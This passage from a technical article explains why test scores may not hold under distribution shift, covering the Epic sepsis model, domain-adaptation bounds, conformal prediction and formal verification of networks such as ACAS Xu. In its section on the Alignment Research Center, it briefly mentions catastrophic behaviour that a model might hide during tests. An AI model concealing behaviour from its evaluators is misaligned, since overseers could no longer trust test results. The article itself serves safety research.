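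The algorithm searches for groups that reverse the ranking, so finding them shows that they exist but not how often they would occur in a hospital. Salaudeen and colleagues also tried to distinguish these groups from examples that are merely difficult, and report that the groups have recognisable content.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes a more general criticism. It derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features. When those conditions hold, the straight line disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks in its audit still show the line, so they probably do not test for reliance on spurious features. The paper recommends using data from natural disruptions, such as a pandemic. If the paper is right, the lines partly result from which test sets researchers happened to build.

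Developers without labels from the new setting can try to estimate accuracy from other signals, such as a model's confidence or how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods of this kind. They failed on data with strong spurious correlations between groups of inputs and the right answers, which is also where test scores are most misleading. When the researchers tested five of the methods on one category of picture at a time, which removes those correlations, the failure did not occur.

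### The Epic sepsis model

Many US hospitals keep their records with software from Epic Systems, which also supplied a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hospitals were already using the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluated it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

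Wong and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC) for Epic's sepsis model, which is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred.

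A difference in how common sepsis was cannot explain the lower AUC. Like the label shift in the spam filter's mail, it would have changed the share of alerts that were false, but not the distribution of scores among patients with sepsis or among those without it, and the AUC depends only on those two distributions. The patients, the hospital's records or its treatment practices must have differed, or Epic must have measured something different. Companies and hospitals can define sepsis differently and disagree about whether to count a warning that comes after treatment has begun. The study therefore shows that the reported figure did not apply at Michigan, but not how much of the gap was due to distribution shift.

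According to the National Academies, training a medical-imaging system tends to achieve a low overall error rate by accepting more mistakes on rare cases. A system trained on a university hospital's patients may then do badly at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas, where those cases are more common. The 2025 results for chest X-rays show that even a good average at the new hospital can conceal a group of patients for whom the model has become worse.

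### Large pretrained models

Developers now often start from a model already trained on a huge and varied collection of data, and either adapt it to their task (fine-tuning) or use it as it is. Such models usually do better on shifted test sets. They may have learned features that work in many conditions, or their training data may have included the conditions in the test.

In 2021 Miller and colleagues found that the effect of pretraining on ImageNet varied with the task. On satellite pictures, pretrained networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images, but their accuracy under shift improved only as much as their better test scores would predict. On photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras in new places, the relationship between test accuracy and accuracy under shift was different for pretrained networks. Miller and colleagues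 suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints helped with the animals but not with satellite pictures, which are all taken from directly overhead.

CLIP, a type of model that learns from web pictures and their captions, became known for recognising objects in sketches and paintings as well as in photographs. Later evidence suggests that its training data explains much of this ability. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on web pictures after removing such artistic images. These models were much worse at recognising objects in artistic images. The original models had not needed to go far outside their training data, because the web contains many drawings.

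Large models can also learn spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) studied two open models, with 11 billion and 7 billion parameters, that answer questions about pictures. The researchers fine-tuned them on examples in which a familiar cue was misleading. As the researchers included more types of misleading cue, the models did better on types they had not seen. But the models became less accurate on ordinary pictures, and the researchers suspect that the models had learned new shortcuts.

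Training on broad data narrows the gap between a model's performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, although it is hard to predict how far this improvement extends. Whether the model generalises or has memorised similar examples makes no difference to a user whose conditions are common on the web, but it matters to a factory with an unusual camera or a clinic with a rare group of patients. If the developer does not publish the training data, outsiders cannot check whether a test was unfamiliar to the model, so they cannot tell whether a good score is evidence of how it will perform in unfamiliar conditions.

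Good results on one shifted test set may not carry over to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines this for fine-tuned language models. It notes that models that do well on familiar data tend to do well on most other data too, which would make a simple comparison misleading. It therefore statistically removes the effect of performance on familiar data before comparing results across the shifted sets.

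### Sound inferences from a test score

A held-out test supports a claim about the average error rate on new inputs from the same distribution, if the developers did not use the test set to choose or tune the model. The size of the test limits the strength of the claim. To show with 95% confidence that a network reaches Lohn's 0.99999997, testers would need to run it on about 108 million independent images without an error. A camera that takes ten images a second would record that many in 3,000 hours, but those images would not be independent.

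If one model is clearly better than another on a held-out test, it will probably also be better on average on data collected in nearly the same way. The ImageNet-V2 results support this, but they do not show that the better model will be better for every group of inputs or that its score will stay the same.

A score on held-out data does not by itself justify a claim about accuracy at a new hospital or in a new city. Even a small sample from the new place is better evidence than a much larger sample from the original one. If doctors label 400 randomly chosen scans from the new hospital and the network gets 340 right, its accuracy there is 85%, give or take about 3.5 points. This estimate holds whatever made the new hospital's scans differ from the training scans, but only while the hospital's patients and equipment stay much the same.

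A sample of 400 scans gives only a rough estimate of the network's accuracy for small groups of patients. If 5% of the patients have a condition, only about 20 of the scans will be theirs. If the network gets 17 of those right, its true accuracy for the group could be anywhere from 62% to 97%. Doctors can narrow the range by labeling more scans from these patients, but they can't do this for a condition that has not yet appeared at the hospital.

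## Statistical guarantees when the input distribution changes

A hospital considering a diagnostic network may have thousands of its own scans but no confirmed diagnoses for them. Its staff can combine these unlabelled scans with the developer's labelled ones to estimate or bound the network's error rate at the hospital. These methods are reliable only if certain assumptions about how the two sets of patients differ are true, and the staff cannot confirm all of these assumptions from the scans alone.

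### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new setting (the target) from its behaviour in the setting where it was trained (the source). For any classifier h in a given class, such as all linear classifiers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

The source error, ε_S(h), is the share of source inputs that h gets wrong. Developers can measure it with a held-out test.

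The divergence term, ½d, measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees in one setting and how often it disagrees in the other. If some pair disagrees on 3% of the old hospital's scans and 10% of the new hospital's, ½d is at least 7 percentage points. Counting disagreements doesn't require diagnoses, so unlabelled scans are enough to estimate ½d.

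The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Nobody can calculate it without labels from the target. When the email user grew tired of her newsletter, for example, λ rose, but the source error and the divergence did not change because her mail looked the same as before. If developers had labels from the target, they could estimate λ, but they could also measure the classifier's error there directly and would not need the bound.

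The bound can be too loose to use even if λ is small. When developers estimate d from m unlabelled inputs from each setting, they must add an allowance for sampling error:

4 · √[(2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here v is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails to hold. For linear classifiers with 999 input variables, v is 1,000. With a million inputs from each setting and 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.68, so the upper bound on the error rate is at least 68%.

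### Why the assumptions are necessary

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a method with no labels from the target needs both a small divergence and a small λ. This holds even under covariate shift, where the right answer to each input stays the same.

Their argument for λ uses a construction like this one. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers up to a million and a classifier can only apply a cut-off, giving one answer below it and the other above. The source contains only odd numbers, and the right answer to all of them is 0. The target contains only even numbers. The two sets interleave so finely that the divergence is almost zero, and covariate shift holds because no number occurs in both. But the right answer to the even numbers could be 0 for all of them or 1 for all of them, and the learner would receive the same data either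 way. Whatever it predicts, and however much data of this kind it has, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it gets at least half the answers wrong in one of them.

Real answers rarely alternate like this. Two scans that differ slightly usually have the same diagnosis, and developers who can defend such an assumption have a stronger basis for a guarantee. The assumption may still not be enough in practice. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. However, most of those examples can be unlabelled, which often makes them much cheaper to collect.

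### Reweighting the test cases

If developers are willing to assume covariate shift, they can reuse their labelled test cases through importance weighting, the correction that engineers apply to simulated cyclists. The weight of each case is now

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, of which 1% show a rare condition, and at the new hospital 20% of patients have it. Each of the 100 rare cases gets a weight of 0.20/0.01, or 20, and each of the 9,900 common ones gets 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. If the network is wrong on 10 rare cases and 99 common ones, its error rate on the original test is 1.09%. Its estimated error rate at the new hospital is

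(10 × 20 + 99 × 0.81) / 10,000 ≈ 2.8%

This estimate relies heavily on 100 cases, so it is less precise than the size of the test suggests. Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / 46,465 ≈ 2,150

The 10,000 cases therefore give about as much information as 2,150 cases from the new hospital. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this formula as a heuristic, and the formula can give too high a number because it ignores where the errors occur. The error rate on rare cases could be about 6 points higher or lower than the measured 10%, so the estimate of 2.8% could be off by about 1.2 points. That is no more precise than an estimate the staff would get from about 740 labelled cases of their own.

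Weighting can't make up for rare cases that are missing from the test set, so developers have to assume that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. They also need the weights, which they usually estimate by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the training data has equal numbers of each and the classifier's output implies that a scan is four times as likely to come from the new hospital as from the source, the scan gets a weight of 4.

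Developers can also use the weights to retrain a model, but this can make the model worse if covariate shift does not hold. In an example adapted from Ben-David and colleagues, a factory cures parts at temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 100°C. Parts cured at 70 to 90°C are faulty and the rest are sound. A model that can only accept parts below some cut-off does best with a cut-off of 70°C, which is wrong about the roughly 10% of parts cured above 90°C. A second factory cures all its parts above 90°C. If they are sound there too, the old model is wrong about every part, and reweighting corrects all the errors. If the second factory uses a different material and its parts are all faulty, the old model is right about every part, and reweighting makes it wrong about all of them. The second factory's temperature records would be the same in both cases, so developers could not tell from them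 whether reweighting would help.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range or set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and the staff want ranges that are right 90% of the time. The basic method has three steps:

1. Set aside labelled cases that the model did not train on, and calculate the size of its error on each.
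2. Find the cut-off that 90% of these errors do not exceed, with a small correction for the limited number of cases.
3. For each new patient, report the prediction plus or minus the cut-off.

If the new patients come from the same distribution as the labelled cases, the range contains the true length of stay with at least 90% probability. This holds however inaccurate the model is, though a less accurate model gives wider ranges.

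Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method by weighting the errors. Each labelled case i counts for a share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [Σw(xⱼ) + w(x)]

where the sum runs over all the labelled cases and x is the new patient. The new patient's own share is w(x) divided by the same total. Because nobody knows the model's error on this patient yet, the method treats it as infinite. The cut-off is the smallest error at which the shares of all errors up to that size add up to 90%.

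Suppose that in the 10,000 labelled cases from before, the model's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 2 days for common cases and between 4 and 8 days for rare ones. Without weights, the cut-off is about 1.8 days, and the ranges would be right for only 73% of patients at the new hospital. With weights, the common cases count for 80%, so the cut-off has to rise to about 6 days to include half of the rare cases as well. The guarantee of 90% then holds on average across patients but not for each group, because the ranges are right for all of the common cases and only half of the rare ones.

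With too few labelled cases, the method gives ranges that are correct but too wide to be useful. If the staff had only 100 labelled cases and one of them was rare, a new rare patient would have a weight of 20 out of a total of 120. The method assigns that weight to an infinite error, and because it is more than 10% of the total, the range would have no limits.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the same approach works for label shift, with weights based on how common each outcome is. But as *KMM-CP* (2026) notes for covariate shift, the guarantee is exact only if the weights are known.

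The 90% is also an average over all the labelled samples that the staff might have drawn, so coverage could be lower for the one they did draw. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives bounds for a single sample. They depend mainly on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (w − 1)² over the source, and on how large the weights are in the most heavily weighted part of the target. In the example the divergence is 3.65, and 10,000 / (1 + 3.65) is again the effective sample size of 2,150. A bound based on the largest weight, 20, would have been much weaker.

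### Guarantees for every nearby distribution

Before a product goes on sale, its developers may have no inputs from the places where people will use it, and without those inputs they cannot calculate weights. They can instead look for a guarantee that holds for every distribution within some distance ρ of the one they tested.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure this with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Their method needs no knowledge of how the model works, so they could apply it to large image networks, whereas earlier certificates had been limited to small models. For a model with a tested error rate e, and ignoring sampling error, their bound simplifies to

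worst error rate = sin²(arcsin √e + arccos(1 − ρ²))

Raising the share of rare cases from 1% to 20% shifts the distribution by a Hellinger distance of about 0.26. With a tested error rate of 1.09%, the upper bound on the error rate after this shift is about 20%, although the true rate at the new hospital would be 2.8%. The bound is much higher because it also covers distributions at the same distance in which the model gets nearly all the new cases wrong.

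Another measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This can cover inputs that never occurred in the tests, provided they are close to ones that did. If moving an input by one unit changes the expected loss (the average penalty for errors) by at most L, then under covariate shift

loss in use ≤ tested loss + ρ · L

Suppose a camera's pictures become 2% darker on average, and each 1% of darkening adds at most 0.01 to the loss. A tested loss of 0.03 could then rise to at most 0.05.

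Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, propose to calculate L from the network's parameters and the loss function. This leaves out any change in the right answers from one input to the next. A model that calls every patient healthy never changes its output, so its calculated L is zero. The formula would then guarantee the same loss among older patients, even though more of them are ill. The proof must also assume that the probability of each answer being right changes slowly as the input changes, which was not true of the odd and even numbers.

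Both kinds of guarantee require a value for ρ. Gokavarapu and colleagues let developers choose it or estimate it from samples with a stated confidence. Estimating it requires data from the new setting. Weber and colleagues' distance covers correct labels as well as inputs, so estimating it also requires labels unless developers assume a particular kind of shift. A chosen value is hard to defend, because nobody can tell by looking at a new scanner whether its images will be at a distance of 0.1 or 0.3.

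Instead of choosing ρ, developers can work backwards from the highest error rate they could accept. If that is 5%, the formula gives a maximum distance of about 0.085, which corresponds to an increase in rare cases from 1% to 4.8%. Doctors may be able to judge whether such an increase is plausible, but they cannot judge the plausibility of a change that nobody has thought to describe.

### Certificates for systems that can decline to answer

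Some systems answer only when they are confident enough and otherwise pass the case to a person. Developers can certify such a system by checking a sample of its answers to show, for example, that at least 90% of its answers are right. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answers they need to check. If 5% of the system's answers are wrong, developers need to check 179 for an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate at 95% confidence. Separate certificates for 50 groups of users require 450 checked answers per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

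They also tested what happens to certificates after a shift, using models that sort requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants. When they raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the categories, from about 6% to 30% (a label shift), the share of answers that were right fell to 75.3%. Weighting with the exact frequencies raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, the system answered 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of its answers were right, below the 90% target.

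To simulate a concept shift, the researchers turned some of the models' confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests, so weights could not correct for the shift. With a 5% shift, new labels brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3%, but the system answered only about half of the requests. With a 10% shift, the system could not be certified.

A monitor that had labels for 5% of requests detected a smaller shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Small shifts are difficult to detect because they require many labelled answers. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, a test at 95% confidence needs about 540 labelled answers for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A system that gets labels for one answer in 20 would have given nearly 11,000 answers by then.

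### Replacing the shift model with fresh samples

Developers can avoid modelling the shift if they can check a random sample of cases in the new conditions. Manoharan (2026) applies this idea to power grids in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*. Grid operators must make sure that losing any one line would not overload another. Fully simulating every possible outage after each change to the grid takes too long, so operators use a quick approximate formula to decide which outages they can skip simulating. The formula can fail under heavy load. On one large test grid under stress, it missed the overloads in 97% of a group of outages that all caused them.

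Manoharan's method draws a new random sample of outages each time the grid's settings change and simulates them fully. It then tries a series of cut-offs on the formula's danger score, starting with the strictest. At each cut-off, it uses the sampled outages that score below the cut-off to calculate an upper limit on the share of all outages below the cut-off that would cause an overload. It stops when this limit exceeds a budget, such as 15%, and keeps the last cut-off that passed. The operators simulate every outage above that cut-off and skip those below it that weren't in the sample.

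The guarantee does not depend on the formula's accuracy or on past data. If the formula is poor, the operators have to simulate more outages. On the large test grid after a shift, 67% of the outages skipped using a cut-off based on historical data resulted in overloads, compared with 1.1% for the new method. Across three test grids, the method saved 29% to 75% of the simulations. The saving fell to 16% in a harder test, where a cost-minimising controller had pushed one of the grids into a more dangerous state.

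A budget of 15% would allow 150 overloads among 1,000 skipped outages, but grid operators normally have to be secure against every credible outage. Manoharan therefore presents the method as a way to set priorities and suggests always simulating the outages with the most serious consequences. With a budget of 1%, the method saved no simulations on the two smaller grids, because each had too few outages to support such a strict claim.

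The method also requires the correct answer quickly. A grid operator can get it from a simulation that takes about 12 milliseconds, provided the simulation is accurate. A hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result, during which the network would keep reading scans from the new patients.

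## Formal verification and analytic estimates for neural networks

Formal verification uses a network's parameters to prove that its output meets some condition for every input in a stated region, however common or rare each input is. Engineers do something similar when they calculate a structure's behaviour over a range of loads. The proof requires neither data from the new conditions nor assumptions about how they differ from the old ones, whereas a statistical guarantee requires one or the other.

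### Proving a property for every input in a region

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU to the total. A network with two such neurons might compute

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

Suppose that a is between 0.4 and 0.6, that b is between 0.1 and 0.3, and that the developers need y to stay below 1. Tests can try only some of the infinitely many inputs. The simplest verification method, interval propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

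- a + b is between 0.5 and 0.9, and a − b is between 0.1 and 0.5.
- Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
- y is at least 0.5 − 0.5, or 0, and at most 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8.

This proves that y stays below 1, but the bound is loose. ReLU changes nothing in this region, so y equals (a + b) − (a − b), or 2b, and its true range is 0.2 to 0.6. The method treats the two neurons separately, so its upper bound is 0.8, which y could reach only if a were 0.6 in one neuron and 0.4 in the other.

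If the developers needed y to be no more than 0.7, this bound would not be enough, but the verifier could split the region in two. The same steps put y between 0.1 and 0.7 both for a between 0.4 and 0.5 and for a between 0.5 and 0.6, which completes the proof. Splitting the region into four parts would narrow the range to between 0.15 and 0.65.

Splitting takes little computation here, but the amount grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of every input produces 32 parts for a network with five inputs. A network that takes a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and the number of parts would have 925 digits.

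Verifiers can instead split on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. Suppose b can now be as high as 0.5, so a − b is between −0.1 and 0.5. Interval propagation puts y between 0 and 1.1. If a − b is positive, y is 2b, which ranges from 0.2 to 1. If a − b is negative, the second neuron outputs zero and y is a + b, which ranges from 0.8 to 1. In each case y is a linear formula whose range a computer can find exactly, and together the cases show that y is between 0.2 and 1.

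Each neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that this verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Modern tools postpone splitting by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. When x is between −0.1 and 0.5, ReLU(x) is at least x and at most (5/6)(x + 0.1). Replacing the second neuron with these lines gives

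a + b − (5/6)(a − b + 0.1) ≤ y ≤ 2b

The left side is lowest when a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, so y is between 0.17 and 1. These bounds are close to the true range and required no splitting. The tool splits only if the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original design looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft and the one it must avoid.

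Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with a verifier called Reluplex. It tries several times to repair a contradiction at a neuron before splitting the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. After splitting on about 10% of the neurons, it could often determine the state of all the others. The table shows some of the results.

| Property | Result |
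|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Proved for the one network checked |
| If it is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
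| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| With a large vertical separation, after a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network checked |

Of the two false properties, the last revealed a real error, an input for which the network's advice disagreed with the original table. After examining the 35 failures of the other property, the researchers decided that the networks were acceptable and the property was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away.

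The proofs for the 41 networks took about 110 hours in total. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the error small, so its results were not proofs in the strictest sense. Tools have improved greatly since then. In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

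### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

Each of these properties concerns a single instruction, but an aircraft has to follow a sequence of instructions to avoid a collision, and each turn changes the network's inputs for the next instruction. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the network and aircraft together as a closed loop.

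The researchers rounded the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network. This left a finite number of possible inputs, so they could run the network on each one they needed. They started from every situation in which the aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and worked backwards one second at a time. If any path led back to two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is inactive, the rounded system could allow a collision. They then made the grid finer and tried again.

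Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that followed every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even under these assumptions, they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, allowed a collision. They could prove the rounded system safe only with tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft it controlled. Giving correct advice when an intruder is directly ahead was therefore not enough to make the whole system safe.

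Newer verifiers can handle some complete control loops by treating the controller and a model of the vehicle as one large network. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that two tools solved all 80 problems about the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone, proving 68 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 12. The drone's motion came from a small network trained to imitate its physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that network matches the drone's actual motion, which engineers still have to check by experiment.

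### What verifiers could do in 2026

α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part of the competition. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting. The table shows its results on five groups of problems.

| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs, VGGNet16 network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
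| Small pictures in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small pictures, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its number of parameters than on how many neurons can change state within the region, and a small region may leave most of them fixed even in a huge network. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are also difficult because they multiply values that both depend on the input, and because their other functions are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and the problems allowed each colour value to change by one step out of 255. The organisers of this group of problems had removed the easiest ones, so the share solved understates what the tools can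 do on typical pictures.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One of the competition's networks, which sorted small pictures into ten categories, classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to two steps. A similar network trained to withstand changes of eight steps had an accuracy of 57% and a proven share of 35%.

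Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, and another tool had 955, which its developer attributed partly to a late bug. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. ACT's result needs independent checking because few of those problems have known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT made ten errors on other problems.

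The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers wrote it in two months, mostly with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. Competition results are still only test evidence, and Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Even a checked proof about exact numbers may not hold for a deployed network that rounds them. If an output is very close to the permitted limit, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding enough to push it over.

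### The specification gap

A proof covers only the region and the property that someone has written down. For ACAS Xu, engineers can specify both using feet and degrees. A car's developers would like to prove that its camera system detects a pedestrian in every picture that contains one, but nobody has a formula for "contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, and developers who had one could use it instead of the network.

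Formal verification of an image classifier usually proves only that its answer for a picture labelled by a person stays the same when each pixel changes slightly. The proof covers patterns of noise that no camera would produce, but it leaves out many ordinary changes. If a pedestrian in a black coat moves one pixel to the left in front of a white wall, the pixels at the edge of the coat change by almost the full range of brightness. The proof doesn't cover the new picture, though any driver would consider it the same scene.

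A proof of this kind also does not cover unlabelled pictures. The 66% figure is the share of test pictures for which a proof succeeded. To predict the share in another city, developers have to make the same assumptions about the input distribution as they would to predict ordinary accuracy.

Researchers have tried to describe more realistic regions. One group of problems in VNN-COMP covers every picture that a camera could take during a small movement. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another group uses a second network to turn five numbers into a picture of a car at a given distance. The verifier then only has to consider ranges of those five numbers, but the proof covers only pictures that the second network can produce, which excludes fog if that network never learned to draw it.

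One benchmark in a verification competition includes a small network that recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers rewrote each question in several ways, converted every version to a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the lists. The task was to prove that the network gave the right answer everywhere in the box. Across this network and a similar one for medical questions, the winning tool proved 418 properties and found counterexamples to 662. A counterexample may be a list of numbers that matches no real sentence. A new way of asking the question may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

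### Estimating average behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate how often a network will behave in a certain way, which is less demanding than proving that it never will. ARC focuses mainly on catastrophic behaviour that is too rare to appear in tests or that a model might hide during them. One of its researchers describes the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

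ARC calls its estimates mechanistic. It has no precise definition of the term, but the main rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The researcher illustrates this by asking for the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

Suppose that 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have a total score of −40. Sampling gives an estimated average score of −40/1,000, or −0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the two scores are about equally common and that one number's score is independent of another's. The unexamined numbers then contribute zero, so the estimate is −40/2³⁰, which is almost zero. If the argument is wrong, the estimate could be very poor. ARC hopes that whenever such an argument fails, it fails for a reason that researchers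 can find and add to the calculation.

For a neural network, ARC starts with a known distribution of inputs and calculates the distribution of values layer by layer. If a neuron's input to ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Sampling would take about 21,000 inputs to estimate this average with a standard error of 1% of its value. Later layers are harder because their values are correlated and no longer normally distributed, so the method also tracks quantities that describe the distribution's shape.

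ARC reports that this method works better than sampling for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks like those in ACAS Xu. The researcher gives no figures for the improvement. The result applies to inputs drawn from a bell curve and to an average over many possible settings of the weights, whereas developers need an estimate for one trained network. Training creates structure that a method designed for typical random weights may miss. ARC wants to record this structure as it forms, because cryptographic arguments suggest that it may be impossible to recover from the finished weights. The researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

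Real inputs are another obstacle, since nobody can deduce from a network's weights what its users will ask. ARC would accept samples of them, reasoning that training may have shaped a model to look good to its developers but has not shaped the outside world that way. Samples can help engineers estimate a failure rate even when they contain no failures. Suppose a device fails whenever a reading exceeds 4, and readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean that is really 0. An engineer who takes 1,000 readings has a 97% chance of seeing no failure. But those readings determine the mean to within about 0.03, so the engineer can calculate the failure rate of 3.2 in 100,000 to within roughly 15%. If extreme readings are more common than a bell curve predicts, the calculation will be wrong, and 1,000 ordinary readings may not reveal the error.

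### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much broader use of formal methods in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Critical infrastructure has to meet high safety standards, and they argue that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They would require developers of AI systems above some level of risk or capability to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the systems' safety.

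Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the model to check that the system meets the specification. They argue that this research could plausibly produce such guarantees while keeping the systems competitive.

The world model has to include every effect that the specification mentions and anything harmful that could really happen. Bak and Tran's model does not meet this requirement because it leaves out turns by the intruder, which real intruders can make. Allowing turns would make the model more conservative but would also make it harder to prove anything. If a fast intruder could turn arbitrarily sharply, it could catch a slow aircraft whatever the network advised. To get a useful guarantee, engineers have to rule out some behaviour,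 and they need evidence that it will not occur.

This is a serious objection to guarantees for general-purpose AI. A model of everything an AI assistant could affect would have to include how people respond to its advice, and nobody has validated equations for that. "Harm" is at least as hard to define as "pedestrian". Even for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs per network, well-understood physics and a clear definition of a near collision, Bak and Tran needed idealised assumptions.

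Supporters can reply that a guarantee could cover only a narrow task, such as controlling a power grid, with a validated model, and could limit the probability of harm instead of excluding it. If an AI system designs a simple controller and supplies a proof that the controller is safe, a small program can also check the proof without analysing the AI system, however large it is. This avoids the problem of scale and is probably the strongest reply, but the proof still depends on the world model and the specification.

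Engineers can also prepare for the model to be wrong. If they assumed that intruders turn by at most 3 degrees a second, a monitor could detect faster turns and hand control to a backup system. They would then have to show that the monitor responds in time and that the backup is safe in conditions the original model excluded.

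## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

A runtime monitor checks a system's inputs, outputs or state during operation and can trigger a fallback. A monitor can detect an intruder turning faster than 3 degrees a second from the intruder's track alone. Detecting that a camera image is unlike the training data is harder, because nobody can write that condition as a formula. Researchers have instead built detectors that learn from familiar inputs and raise an alarm when a new input differs too much from them.

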